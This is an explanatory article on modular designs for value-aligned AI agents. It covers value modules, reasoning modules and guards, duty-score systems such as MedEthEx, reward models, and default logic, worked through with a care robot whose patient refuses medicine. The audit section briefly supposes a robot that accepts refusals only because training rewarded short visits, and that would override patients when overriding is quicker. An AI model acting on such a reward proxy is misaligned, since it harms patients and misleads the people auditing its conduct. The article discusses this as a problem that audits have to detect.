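# Modular architectures for value-aligned AI: separate components for values, reasoning and action

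## What it means to build an agent from separate value, reasoning and action modules

A modular architecture for value-aligned AI has separate components for storing an agent's values, working out what those values require in a given situation, and choosing an action. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a chat assistant that can send messages. It is value-aligned to the extent that its actions fit the values of the people it affects. The usual alternative is a monolithic agent, in which a single trained policy (the function that maps the agent's internal state to its next action) handles goals, moral constraints and choice of action together.

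Developers produce such a policy by training a neural network, which means adjusting its numerical weights step by step until its outputs score better on some measure. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes the measure in reinforcement learning as reward, a positive or negative number that follows each action. The agent learns by trial and error to accumulate reward. Many current agents are built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text.

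Suppose a care robot offers a patient medicine and the patient refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient in an hour, or notify the doctor. Respect for the patient's decision favours accepting the refusal. But people sometimes refuse because they are tired or confused, and some missed doses are dangerous, so a reminder or a call to the doctor may be better. Someone has to decide how the robot weighs these considerations, and its designers have to choose which part of the system encodes that decision.

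### From one policy to a pipeline

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write an agent as two functions that run at every time step *t*:

$$b_t = u(b_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t)$$

The state update *u* combines the old internal state *b* with the new observation *o*, and the policy π maps the resulting state to an action *a*. For the robot, the observation includes the patient's words and the camera image. The state includes the prescription, the time of the last dose and anything stored from earlier visits. The action is a sentence, a movement or a message to the doctor. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same two functions, but its update also includes the agent's last action.

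These equations fit almost everything. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) counts parameters, memory, weights and update rules as state, and points out that one can fold any further inner function into *u*. A modular robot and a monolithic robot could therefore have the same functions *u* and π, and behave identically in every situation, while differing in how they compute those functions.

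One can start by dividing the state. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) writes it as a list of compartments: memory, a world model (a component that predicts what will follow from an action), goals, internal reward. Labelled compartments put no limit on how the policy mixes their contents, though. A modular agent limits the mixing by breaking π itself into steps:

$$v_t = \mathrm{Values}(o_t)$$
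$$d_t = \mathrm{Reason}(v_t, o_t)$$
$$a_t^{\mathrm{prop}} = \mathrm{Select}(d_t, o_t)$$
$$a_t = \mathrm{Guard}(a_t^{\mathrm{prop}}, d_t, o_t)$$

The value module supplies the values *v* relevant to the situation. The reasoning module applies them and derives a verdict *d*. The action selector proposes an action based on the verdict and the task, and the guard allows, blocks or replaces it. Each module also keeps an internal state, which the notation omits. Jahn and colleagues' GRACE architecture has this structure but combines values and reasoning in one module.

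In the robot, the value module might contain the principles that a patient's refusal should carry weight and that serious harm must be reported. The reasoning module applies these principles to this patient and this medicine, and might conclude that the robot may accept the refusal or remind the patient later, but may not call the doctor over a dose that can wait. The selector picks the reminder because it is most likely to get the patient to take the medicine today. The guard checks the sentence the robot is about to speak and blocks it if it amounts to a threat.

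The selector receives the raw observation as well as the verdict, because its choice of action depends on where the patient is and whether the patient is awake. But this means it can also choose an action from the observation alone.

### Separate programs, separate jobs, separable weights

Calling a system modular can mean three different things. The system may be designed as separate programs with declared inputs and outputs. Its parts may do separate jobs, so that damage to one part impairs only that part's job. Or researchers may be able to find separable groups of weights that serve different purposes within a single trained network. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, and much confusion about modular agents comes from inferring one from another.

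An agent can have separate modules that don't affect what it does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined an open repository whose documentation lists 25 cognitive mechanisms, including a theory of mind and a causal reasoning engine. In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reaches any production output. The other seven reach output only partially, four of them only as decorative text or inert metadata, and no module influences control flow. One filter is connected to four other modules but never calls them. The fault lay in the implementation, at least in the two modules the researchers tried to repair. The repairs raised a planner's success rate from 0.028 to 1.000 and reduced a controller's error by 52%.

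This evidence comes from one repository, which Chen and colleagues do not claim is typical. Language-model agents judged the modules, and the team did not check whether a second set of auditors would agree. But the team also ran interventions on 11 modules with predictions fixed in advance, and 53 of 61 came out as predicted. That is enough to show that a module's presence in a diagram is not evidence that it works.

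Training also does not reliably make separate modules specialize. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a toy network from two modules of 25 neurons, each of which saw one handwritten digit. To solve the task, the modules needed to exchange roughly one bit of information to determine whether the two digits had the same parity. The researchers then varied the fraction of possible connections between the modules. The modules were still only weakly specialized at structural modularity values above 0.4 (complete disconnection gives 0.5), where by their formula fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections exist. Specialization rose sharply only close to complete separation.

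Another of their findings seems likely to apply to care robots, though a robot is far more complex than a network of 50 neurons. Specialization did not emerge when the two inputs were strongly correlated, because each input could then be predicted from the other. In a ward where patients nearly always take their medicine, "do what the patient wants" and "deliver the dose" lead to the same action almost every day. Training on records from that ward does little to make two modules learn the principles separately, even though the principles conflict when a patient occasionally refuses a dose.

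In a closer example from robotics, many recent robots use a planner to turn images and instructions into a rough plan, such as a series of waypoints, and an executor to turn that plan into movement. The executor can usually also see the planner's internal representation of the images and the instruction. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) observes that, with this access, ordinary training on errors does not force the executor to rely on the plan. Likewise, such training would not force the care robot's selector to rely on the verdict.

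Conversely, networks that nobody divided into modules can turn out to have them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons most important for each of 46 tasks in six language models. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Overwriting the activity of those neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and accuracy in other domains by 2.5%. The effect was weakest for social reasoning (7.9% against 2.0%). None of the four domains isolates values from choice of action, so the result doesn't show whether a language model's values are in a separable part of the network.

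Examining neurons one at a time can also miss such parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. In one kind of recurrent network, removing individual neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00 for two unrelated tasks. Removing suitably chosen combinations of activity across many neurons gave 0.47, so the tasks were separable even though they shared neurons.

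### Four complaints against a single policy

Jahn and colleagues argue that most current agents have a "flattening problem", in which training compresses two questions, what gets the job done and what is permissible, into one function π. They trace four defects to this problem.

- Opacity. The grounds of a decision sit somewhere in the weights, so a nurse who asks why the robot called the doctor has nowhere to look. If this is right, people with access to a modular robot's intermediate messages should explain and predict its choices better than people who study a monolithic robot with the same effort.
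- Brittleness. Norms that exist only implicitly in a trained policy tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. One would test this with refusals unlike any in the training data, such as a patient who nods and then hides the pill.
- Lack of contestability. The patient's family cannot point to the rule they object to and get it changed. The test is whether a correction changes the robot's conduct in the cases it was meant for and leaves the rest alone.
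- Difficulty of verification. Any safety check has to cover the whole policy, because there is no smaller piece to check. The modular robot does better only if guarantees about its parts add up to a guarantee about the robot.

No measurements support these arguments yet. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, but Jahn and colleagues leave the evaluation to future work, including how much the moral constraints reduce task performance.

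The argument from contestability looks the strongest, since nobody can amend a rule that is not explicit. However, the amendment still has to affect the agent's actions, and in Chen and colleagues' repository it would not have. The argument from brittleness looks the weakest, because engineers of self-driving cars make the same complaint about modular systems, whose hand-written rules did not cover unusual traffic. This suggests brittleness depends more on whether people wrote the norms by hand than on whether the norms have their own module.

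A separate value module helps an agent justify its decisions only if the module's contents can serve as reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik object that an agent trained by reinforcement can offer no real justification of its decisions beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". The same problem can arise in a modular agent, because a designer could build the value module as a reward model, a network trained to score outcomes by how well people would probably rate them. The robot's explanation for calling the doctor would still be that the call scored higher.

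### The case for one trained system

Information is also lost at every boundary between modules. If the message to the action selector is "refusal: valid", the selector does not receive information about the slurred speech or trembling hand that might have made a doctor's visit urgent. The interface designer has to anticipate which information will matter. A single network has no such bottleneck, and training adjusts all its parts together, so each adapts to what the others do.

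The largest test of this argument has been in self-driving cars. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the older design as a chain of perception, prediction, planning and control modules, and the newer one as a single network that maps sensor data to steering and acceleration. Joint training adjusts every layer of this network to reduce error in the final output. In principle, the network can then learn internal representations that suit the whole task, whereas those of a separately built module would suit only its subtask. They report that by 2024–2025 such systems had begun to surpass modular ones in performance and passenger comfort. They also grant that the modular design is easier to debug and that engineers can replace its parts independently.

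Tesla knowingly gave up the advantages of a modular design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that Tesla had used an explicit, modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". That difficulty applies directly to the value module, the component whose purpose is to hold values in explicit form.

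Waymo, its competitor, disagrees about the risk. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces dangers, since even the best models hallucinate. Each company is defending its own product. Waymo's design is itself a compromise between modular and end-to-end systems. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), its components train end to end and exchange learned numerical representations, but they also use compact structured descriptions of objects and roads.

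The argument about lost information applies as fully to the refused medicine as it does to driving. The argument from joint training is weaker there, because it depends on having an error signal worth adapting to. Carmakers have fleets that record human driving on an enormous scale, including the moments when a driver takes over. A care robot would see few serious refusals, and no instrument can measure whether it treated the patient with respect. Somebody would have to decide which outcomes count as errors before training could begin, and that decision would involve much of what Elluswamy found hard to codify.

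### What an audit of the robot would have to establish

To audit an agent is to examine which values it acts on, whether those values affect its actions, and whether its records show this. This definition doesn't require modules, so an auditor could in principle examine a monolithic robot by intervening on its weights and activity, much as Han and colleagues do with language models.

A robot's good behavior doesn't show that it acts for the right reasons. Suppose the robot rightly accepts the patient's refusal. It may have done so because the patient's decision counts, or because accepting ends the visit sooner and its training rewarded short visits. Knoks and Slavkovik draw this distinction for people. Someone who gives to a medical charity because patients are dying responds fittingly, while someone who makes the same donation because most doctors have brown eyes does not. In the robot,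 the difference would show when accepting a refusal takes longer than overriding it, because a robot that accepts refusals only to shorten visits would then override the patient.

So the auditor has to find out what the robot's values are, including which prevails when a refusal endangers the patient, and then change one of them while holding everything else fixed. If the auditor sets the weight on the patient's refusal to zero and the robot still accepts refusals exactly as before, that value was not causing it to accept them. The auditor also has to check how the log is produced. An entry that reads "refusal respected" counts as evidence only if it comes from the computation that produced the action, because a separate routine could write the same words after any action.

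For each module, Chen and colleagues ask what it computes, whether it is a real algorithm or only a rule table, a stub or a name, whether its result reaches an output, and what side effects it has. Side effects are easy to overlook. In the repository they examined, a memory module reset the whole program's random-number generator, which affected a coin flip in an unrelated module.

When an agent's parts are explicit, outsiders can at least make demands about them. The post *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* treats an agent as a set of interconnected building blocks, and proposes that the people affected by it should be able to demand particular blocks, as they already do of governments and companies. A commenter replied that models learned from scratch sometimes spread their knowledge in ways that are hard to edit out, so showing that an edit worked requires testing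 the system. Likewise, a hospital that deletes the robot's rule about notifying doctors would still have to stage some refusals and check whether the calls stop, because the action selector may have separately learned to make them.

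## How a value module represents values

A hospital has to know what the value module contains before it can change how the care robot treats refusals. The module might hold a table of scores, a ranked list of values, a reward formula or the weights of a neural network. Designers can also store values as default rules or arguments, but those are hard to separate from the reasoning that uses them. The formats differ in what people can write into them and what an auditor can read back.

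Suppose the module scores the robot's three options on the patient's welfare, the patient's autonomy (the right to decide about one's own treatment) and the task of delivering the medicine. These invented scores run from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction:

| Action | Welfare | Autonomy | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Remind in an hour | 0 | 0 | +1 |
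| Notify the doctor | +2 | −2 | +2 |

A nurse can read this table line by line and object to a single entry. She might argue that notifying the doctor should score only −1 on autonomy, since the patient can still refuse. A technician could then change that entry and leave the other eight alone. To determine which action is best, the robot also needs a way to rank the rows.

### Duty scores learned from experts' cases

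*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on almost the same dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx represents each action by its scores on three duties from biomedical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. These are prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them.

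Each score has a stated meaning. On nonmaleficence, −2 means that the action will probably cause severe, preventable harm. On autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous, and +1 if the worker doubts this, for example because the patient relied on false information.

Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and colleagues had the program learn a ranking from four cases on which they took ethicists to agree:

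- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. The worker should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The worker should try again.
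- A patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and his doctor believes the refusal stems from depression. The worker should try again.

For each case, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's. In the antibiotic case, the differences are −4 on nonmaleficence, −4 on beneficence and +3 on autonomy. The program then applies inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. It produced four clauses, each of which sets minimum differences on the three duties. One action ranks above another if any clause holds. Under these clauses, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or beneficence severely.

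Anderson and colleagues report that this principle also gives the right answer in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. They took the right answers from two bioethicists and the project's own ethicist, so the result mainly shows that four cases were enough to recover those people's opinions.

They chose logical clauses because they thought a weighted sum of duties could not express how the duties relate. The arithmetic of their own cases bears this out. Write *n*, *b* and *a* for the weights on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The antibiotic case and the chemotherapy case then require:

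$$3a > 4(n+b), \qquad n+b > a$$

Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which no positive weight satisfies. However, this result depends on the scale. If the experts had scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal at +5 instead of +2, weights of 2, 2 and 3 would fit all four cases. Choosing the range of scores is itself a moral judgment, and it can determine whether a simple sum works.

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) made choosing the duties and their ranges part of the learning. GenEth starts with no list of duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and if two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes them or widen the range of an existing score. In an example about when a car should take control from its driver, the range for imminent harm to people widened from ±1 to ±2 with the fourth case, in which there is a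 bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind.

An auditor can trace each GenEth clause to the cases behind it and spot bad clauses by reading them. Under one clause learned from those four driving cases, the preferable action is whichever keeps the car better in its lane, however much harm to people it risks. None of the four cases contradicts that clause, but someone who reads it can immediately think of a case that does.

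The format has no place for a consideration that nobody has listed, such as a patient's nodding and then hiding the pill. Anderson and colleagues also combine a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level. MedEthEx gets its scores by asking a human user questions and converting the answers into levels. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes putting this kind of learned principle into a simulated and a real robot. A robot without a human user to answer questions has to get its scores from its own sensors and software. If a neural network scores a patient's refusal as +2 on autonomy, people can read that score in the table but can't see why the network chose it.

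Later designers kept the duties but stored them differently. *METHAD*, another medical ethics adviser, stores Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics in a fuzzy cognitive map, a graph whose nodes influence one another through causal links.

### Values tied to measurable properties

A value taxonomy starts from abstract values that should apply everywhere, whereas duty scores start from particular dilemmas. The best-known taxonomy is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. A person or agent then ranks these by importance.

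Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* examined 57 articles and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. The nearest thing to a consensus definition is "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Many articles that cite Schwartz use only some of his ten values. This probably loses much of what his theory offers, because the theory also describes which values conflict (benevolence and power, for instance) and which support each other.

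An ordering is easy to read. If the robot's module stores "autonomy, then welfare, then task", the family can see that autonomy comes first. But an ordering has no degrees, so it cannot express the view that a large gain in welfare justifies a small intrusion on autonomy. A robot that followed it strictly would accept every refusal, however dangerous the missed dose. The ordering also doesn't define autonomy in terms that a robot could check.

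Sierra, Osman, Montes and colleagues have tried to fill that gap, in a line of work that *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) cites and that concerns the norms of groups as well as single agents. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Osman and d'Inverno's definition of values and separates two things that people often run together. Each value $v_i$ has its own alignment function $A_{v_i}$, which returns a number for how well something fits that value. The list of these functions is the grounding:

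$$G_V = (A_{v_1}, \dots, A_{v_m})$$

The agent's value system is a further function that combines the grounded values according to how much each one matters to that agent. Two hospitals could therefore agree on what respects a patient's autonomy and still disagree about how far autonomy outweighs welfare. An auditor can ask about each of these separately, which is not possible with the ordering alone.

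*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) ties the numbers more explicitly to facts. Each value *v* has a set of properties $\Phi_v$ that a state of the world may satisfy. The preference between two states *s* and *s′* under that value, on a scale from −1 to 1, depends on the probability that each state has those properties:

$$R_v(s,s') = f_v\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\; P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big)$$

For the robot, the properties for autonomy might be that the patient understood the choice and that nobody overrode it. A query compares the state after a reminder with the state after a call to the doctor, and returns one number for autonomy and another for welfare. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), the agent also assesses statements about the world against its own value profile. It looks for an action that is good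 enough by its values, and need not find the best one.

In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza describe a procedure for choosing the properties. The people with a stake in a system first agree on labels such as "safety", then turn the labels into observable features, and finally set scoring functions and targets. In their city traffic example, the features include the number and severity of accidents, fuel consumption and average speed. In the ward, "autonomy" might be measured as the share of refusals that the robot accepts without asking again.

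Anyone can audit that measure from the robot's records, but it captures autonomy poorly, because a robot would score perfectly by accepting refusals from patients too confused to understand what they are refusing. Noriega and Plaza want alignment to be objectively measurable, but an auditor may confirm that the robot meets its target without learning whether the target reflects the value well.

### One reward or several

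A reward function computes the agent's reward for each action or outcome, and designers can write it by hand. JEREMY, an earlier program by Anderson and colleagues, uses a handwritten function for the utilitarian theory that the right action produces the greatest net pleasure. The user estimates each affected person's pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. Anderson and colleagues abandoned this format on moral grounds, because a sum of pleasures can justify killing one person to save five.

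*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues, by contrast, that a properly programmed agent may eventually have a single duty, to bring expected welfare to a satisfactory level. The refused-medicine table would then have only a welfare column, and the harm of being overruled would count only if the welfare estimate included it.

The more common approach is to keep several values and add them up. The sums for the refused medicine are below, with equal weights and with autonomy counted twice:

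| Action | Equal weights | Autonomy counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 1 | 3 |
| Remind in an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Notify the doctor | 2 | 0 |

With equal weights, the robot calls the doctor. Accepting and reminding tie, although accepting risks some harm to respect the patient's decision and reminding does neither. The total also no longer shows the −2 for autonomy. A harmless action that scored (0, 0, +2) would have the same total as calling the doctor, so a guard that received only totals could not block serious violations of autonomy. When autonomy counts twice, calling the doctor falls from first place to last, which no one could work out from the original totals alone.

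No set of positive weights makes the reminder the best action. Let *w*, *a* and *t* be the weights on welfare, autonomy and task. The reminder beats accepting only if *w* + *t* exceeds 2*a*, and it beats notifying only if 2*a* exceeds 2*w* + *t*. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is negative. Yet the reminder is the only option that violates nothing, and many nurses would choose it. An action selector can apply a rule that favours the reminder if it receives all three scores, but not if it receives only their weighted sum.

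*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies errors of this kind in general form. It models human value as a function of many attributes:

$$f(x) = U\big(L_1(x), \dots, L_n(x)\big)$$

Each $L_i$ measures something people care about, and *U* always rises when any attribute does. The paper covers proxies that include every attribute and get only the trade-offs wrong. The two columns of totals likewise differ only in their trade-offs. Both count welfare, autonomy and task as good, but a different action has the highest total in each. An auditor therefore has to check the module's weights as well as whether any value is missing.

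Designers can avoid some of this by having the reward function return a vector, with one number per value, and leaving the weights visible. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses this format for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. Its scoring instructions define the gain on each value over a whole sequence of actions, and the agent's private weights then turn the gains into a total. The instructions specify that gains depend on context. For example, reading a book adds more "enrichment" if the agent turns on the light first, and wiping an already clean table adds less and less.

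The refused medicine example also needs a function that takes the history as input. The first reminder may deserve 0 on autonomy, but the fifth in an afternoon is closer to harassment, and the function can return −2 for it. A fixed table of actions cannot show this difference unless someone adds a row for every history. However, an auditor then has to examine a function instead of reading nine numbers.

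### Reward models learned from comparisons

Often nobody can write the reward function, but people can say which of two results they prefer. Developers can train a reward model on such choices. Raters compare pairs of outputs, and the training assumes that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, in which $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the network's scores for outputs *i* and *j*:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

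Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The trained network can then give a single score to any output, including outputs no rater saw. If it gave notifying a score of 2 and reminding a score of 1, it would predict that raters prefer notifying 73% of the time.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so zero has no special meaning, and the format doesn't distinguish a forbidden action from one that is merely less good. On MedEthEx's scale, by contrast, zero means that a duty is neither satisfied nor violated.

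A single score also hides disagreement. The 73% might mean that most raters firmly want the doctor told and a minority firmly object, or that every rater hesitates. The difference would matter a great deal to a family that wants to contest the robot's conduct.

The formula also forces preferences into a consistent order. If raters favour accepting over reminding by 2 to 1, and reminding over notifying by 2 to 1, the scores imply that they favour accepting over notifying by 4 to 1. But raters might favour notifying over accepting, perhaps because comparing those two options makes them think about the risk of harm. The model would then get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

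MedEthEx also learns from comparisons, but an expert first describes both actions in terms of named duties. A reward model receives the whole transcript and has to form its own features. This can help, since it may detect details that the expert's description leaves out, such as slurred speech. However, the values end up spread across the network's weights, and an auditor cannot find the one weight that represents the patient's refusal.

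The auditor can only probe the reward model, for example by submitting two transcripts that are identical except that the patient is lucid in one and confused in the other, and comparing the scores. Each probe covers one kind of difference, and its result may change if the transcripts are worded differently. So although a reward model is a separate module, it may be no easier to interpret than the monolithic policy it was meant to improve on. With a separate reward model for each value, the auditor could see which value drove a verdict, but not why, for example, the autonomy model gave a particular refusal a low score.

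### Measuring a language model's values

Researchers have recently used these formats to describe the values of language models, and the results are relevant to whether a designer could fill in a score table by asking a model. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious method of having several models rate how strongly a text supports a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. They sampled 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values. For 48% of the items, the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value.

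Kim and colleagues then had the models compare texts, mostly two at a time, and turned the comparisons into scores with the Plackett-Luce formula, which reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs. This made the models much more consistent with one another. Disagreements over the sign fell to 29%, and the average variance between models fell from 12.6 to 2.1. Agreement with existing human labels on the sign rose only slightly, from 82.5% to 86.8%. In a separate study, 25 human evaluators' choices between pairs of texts matched the models' scores 85.3% of the time.

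A 29% rate of disagreement over the sign is still high for anything a robot would act on. In the refused-medicine table, changing the sign in the autonomy column turns a violation into a satisfaction.

Kim and colleagues fit the formula separately for each value, and they warn that the scores are not comparable across values. A 6 for benevolence and a 6 for security each describe a position among texts about that value. Before adding such scores or offsetting one against another, someone has to decide how much weight a point on each scale gets, and measurement can't determine that.

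The team also tried to specify values in this format. They asked ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet (both since replaced by newer models), to answer questions while holding a given value at a strength from −2 to +2. The models combined similar values roughly as requested, but when values were opposed, they tended to favour one and neglect the other. When the researchers specified five values at once, the one set to +2 dominated, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. A designer who wrote "welfare +1, autonomy +2, task −1" into a prompt would probably get a model that emphasized autonomy and only loosely followed the other two settings.

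Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, question whether one list of numbers can describe a model. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using survey questions set in 625 scenarios, and mapped the answers to Schwartz's ten values. The answers changed with the scenario. Pressure from social norms significantly shifted eight of the ten values, and pressure from hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while universalism and benevolence hardly shifted.

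Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answered also changed the scores, and on average raised hedonism (0.056) and achievement (0.047) the most. It made the models 10% to 14% less sensitive to economic, social and hierarchical pressure, and 13% more sensitive to risk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's values should be described as a distribution that depends on its weights, the prompt and its reasoning, and that a fixed vector is inadequate. Their account of those three influences explains about 60% of the variance on average.

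The preprint's evidence that models waver when a question is repeated comes from an emoji-prediction task, which has little to do with values. The preprint also reports a fall in overall sensitivity from 1.58 to 1.39 as 8%, when it is 12%. Its scores come from survey answers, and a model that endorses benevolence in a survey may still call the doctor whenever that ends the visit sooner. The dependence on context is nevertheless plausible, because Kim and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt moved direct ratings by 3.6 points on average and comparison-based scores by 2.3. A hospital that used a language model to fill in the robot's score table would have to repeat the measurement with the prompts the robot actually uses. It would also have to check dangerous refusals especially carefully, because risk was the only kind of pressure that reasoning made the models more sensitive to.

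## How a reasoning module works out what is permitted

The reasoning module has to combine the stored values, whether scores or a ranking, with the facts of the case to decide what the care robot may do when a patient refuses a dose. Fixed rules are hard to use for this because they have exceptions. "Respect a refusal", for example, should give way when a missed dose threatens the patient's life, and nobody can list every exception in advance. Several designs therefore use default rules, which hold unless a stronger rule overrides them.

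### Default rules and their priorities

The philosopher John Horty worked out a logic of such rules in his book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), and Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, adapt it for artificial agents. A default theory has three parts:

$$\Delta = \langle \mathcal{W}, \mathcal{D}, < \rangle$$

$\mathcal{W}$ contains the known facts. $\mathcal{D}$ contains the default rules, each of the form X → Y, where the fact X counts in favour of actions of kind Y. The symbol < orders the rules by priority, so $\delta_1 < \delta_2$ means that rule 2 prevails over rule 1. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

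Two rules are enough for the refused medicine:

$$\delta_1: \text{Refusal} \rightarrow \text{Respect} \qquad\qquad \delta_2: \text{Harm} \rightarrow \text{Report}$$

Under rule 1, the robot should respect a refusal. Under rule 2, it should report foreseeable serious harm to the doctor. Suppose the ward staff believe that calling the doctor about a refused dose overrides the refusal, so the robot cannot do both. Someone has to enter this among the facts, as ¬(Respect ∧ Report). If the staff saw no conflict, they would leave the entry out. Both rules would then apply, and the robot would have to accept the refusal and also call the doctor.

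Horty's method tests sets of rules that an agent might act on, which he calls scenarios. Within a scenario, a rule is binding if it meets three conditions:

- The facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in the scenario, imply the rule's premise. In Horty's terms, they trigger the rule.
- The same facts and conclusions do not imply the opposite of the rule's own conclusion.
- No triggered rule of higher priority has a conclusion that contradicts it.

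A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding within it. An ideal reasoner would act on a proper scenario.

If the patient refuses a vitamin pill, the only fact is Refusal. Nothing triggers rule 2, so the only proper scenario contains rule 1 alone, and the robot has to respect the refusal. If the patient refuses a heart drug and serious harm is foreseeable, the facts trigger both rules, and there are four scenarios to test:

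| Scenario | Binding rules if rule 2 has priority | Binding rules if neither has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Rule 1 | none | 1 |
| Rule 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both rules | none | none |

If rule 2 has priority, only the third scenario matches its own binding rules, so the robot has to report. Acting on rule 1 alone fails the test because rule 2 defeats rule 1. If neither rule has priority, the second and third scenarios both pass, leaving two defensible courses of action and no way to choose between them. Baum and colleagues take this to mean that the robot ought to do one or the other. Horty considers both this reading and another, in which the robot has both duties and will violate one whatever it does.

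All weighing of likelihood and severity happens before this calculation, in whatever software decides whether the harm counts as serious and foreseeable. Once "serious harm is foreseeable" is among the facts, rule 2 prevails whether the chance of harm is 10% or 90%.

### GRACE from observation to action

Jahn and colleagues use Horty's logic in the Moral Module, GRACE's combined value and reasoning module. Three equations describe how the parts fit together:

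$$\Phi_{\text{perm}} = \mathrm{MM}_{b_t^{\mathrm{MM}}}(o_t)$$
$$a_{\text{prop}} = \mathrm{DMM}_{b_t^{\mathrm{DMM}}}(\Phi_{\text{perm}}, o_t)$$
$$a_t = \mathrm{Guard}_{b_t^{\mathrm{G}}}(a_{\text{prop}}, \Phi_{\text{perm}}, o_t)$$

The Moral Module (MM) takes the observation and returns $\Phi_{\text{perm}}$, a set of permitted action types. An action type describes a course of conduct, such as "report the risk of harm", that many sequences of words and movements can fit. The Decision-Making Module (DMM) wraps the original agent, which can be a language model or almost anything else, and proposes one concrete action. The Guard blocks the action if it fits no permitted type, and may then request another proposal or suggest an action itself.

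Jahn and colleagues have the Moral Module reason about types of action because people have reasons to respect privacy, but not to produce one particular string of words. When the patient refuses the heart drug and rule 2 has priority, the module sends the set {Report}. The Decision-Making Module might then propose dialling a number, and the Guard would reject the call if the number belonged to a neighbour instead of the doctor. The Moral Module can also send its reasons with the set, so the wrapped agent can learn why some actions are forbidden.

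The rules come partly from a Moral Advisor, who may be a human overseer, an expert committee or another system. The advisor looks at an action *a* in a situation *s* and returns nothing if the action was acceptable. Otherwise the feedback is a triple:

$$\mathrm{MA}(a, s) = (a, \varphi, P)$$

It means that instead of *a*, the agent should have done something of type φ, for reason *P*.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The message reveals a location, which triggers only the privacy rule. The only permitted type of action is therefore to protect the location, so the assistant can't usefully alert anyone and does nothing. The advisor responds with the triple (idle, report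 the risk, harm was foreseeable). The Moral Module has no such rule, so it adds one and ranks it above every rule the case triggered, here only the privacy rule.

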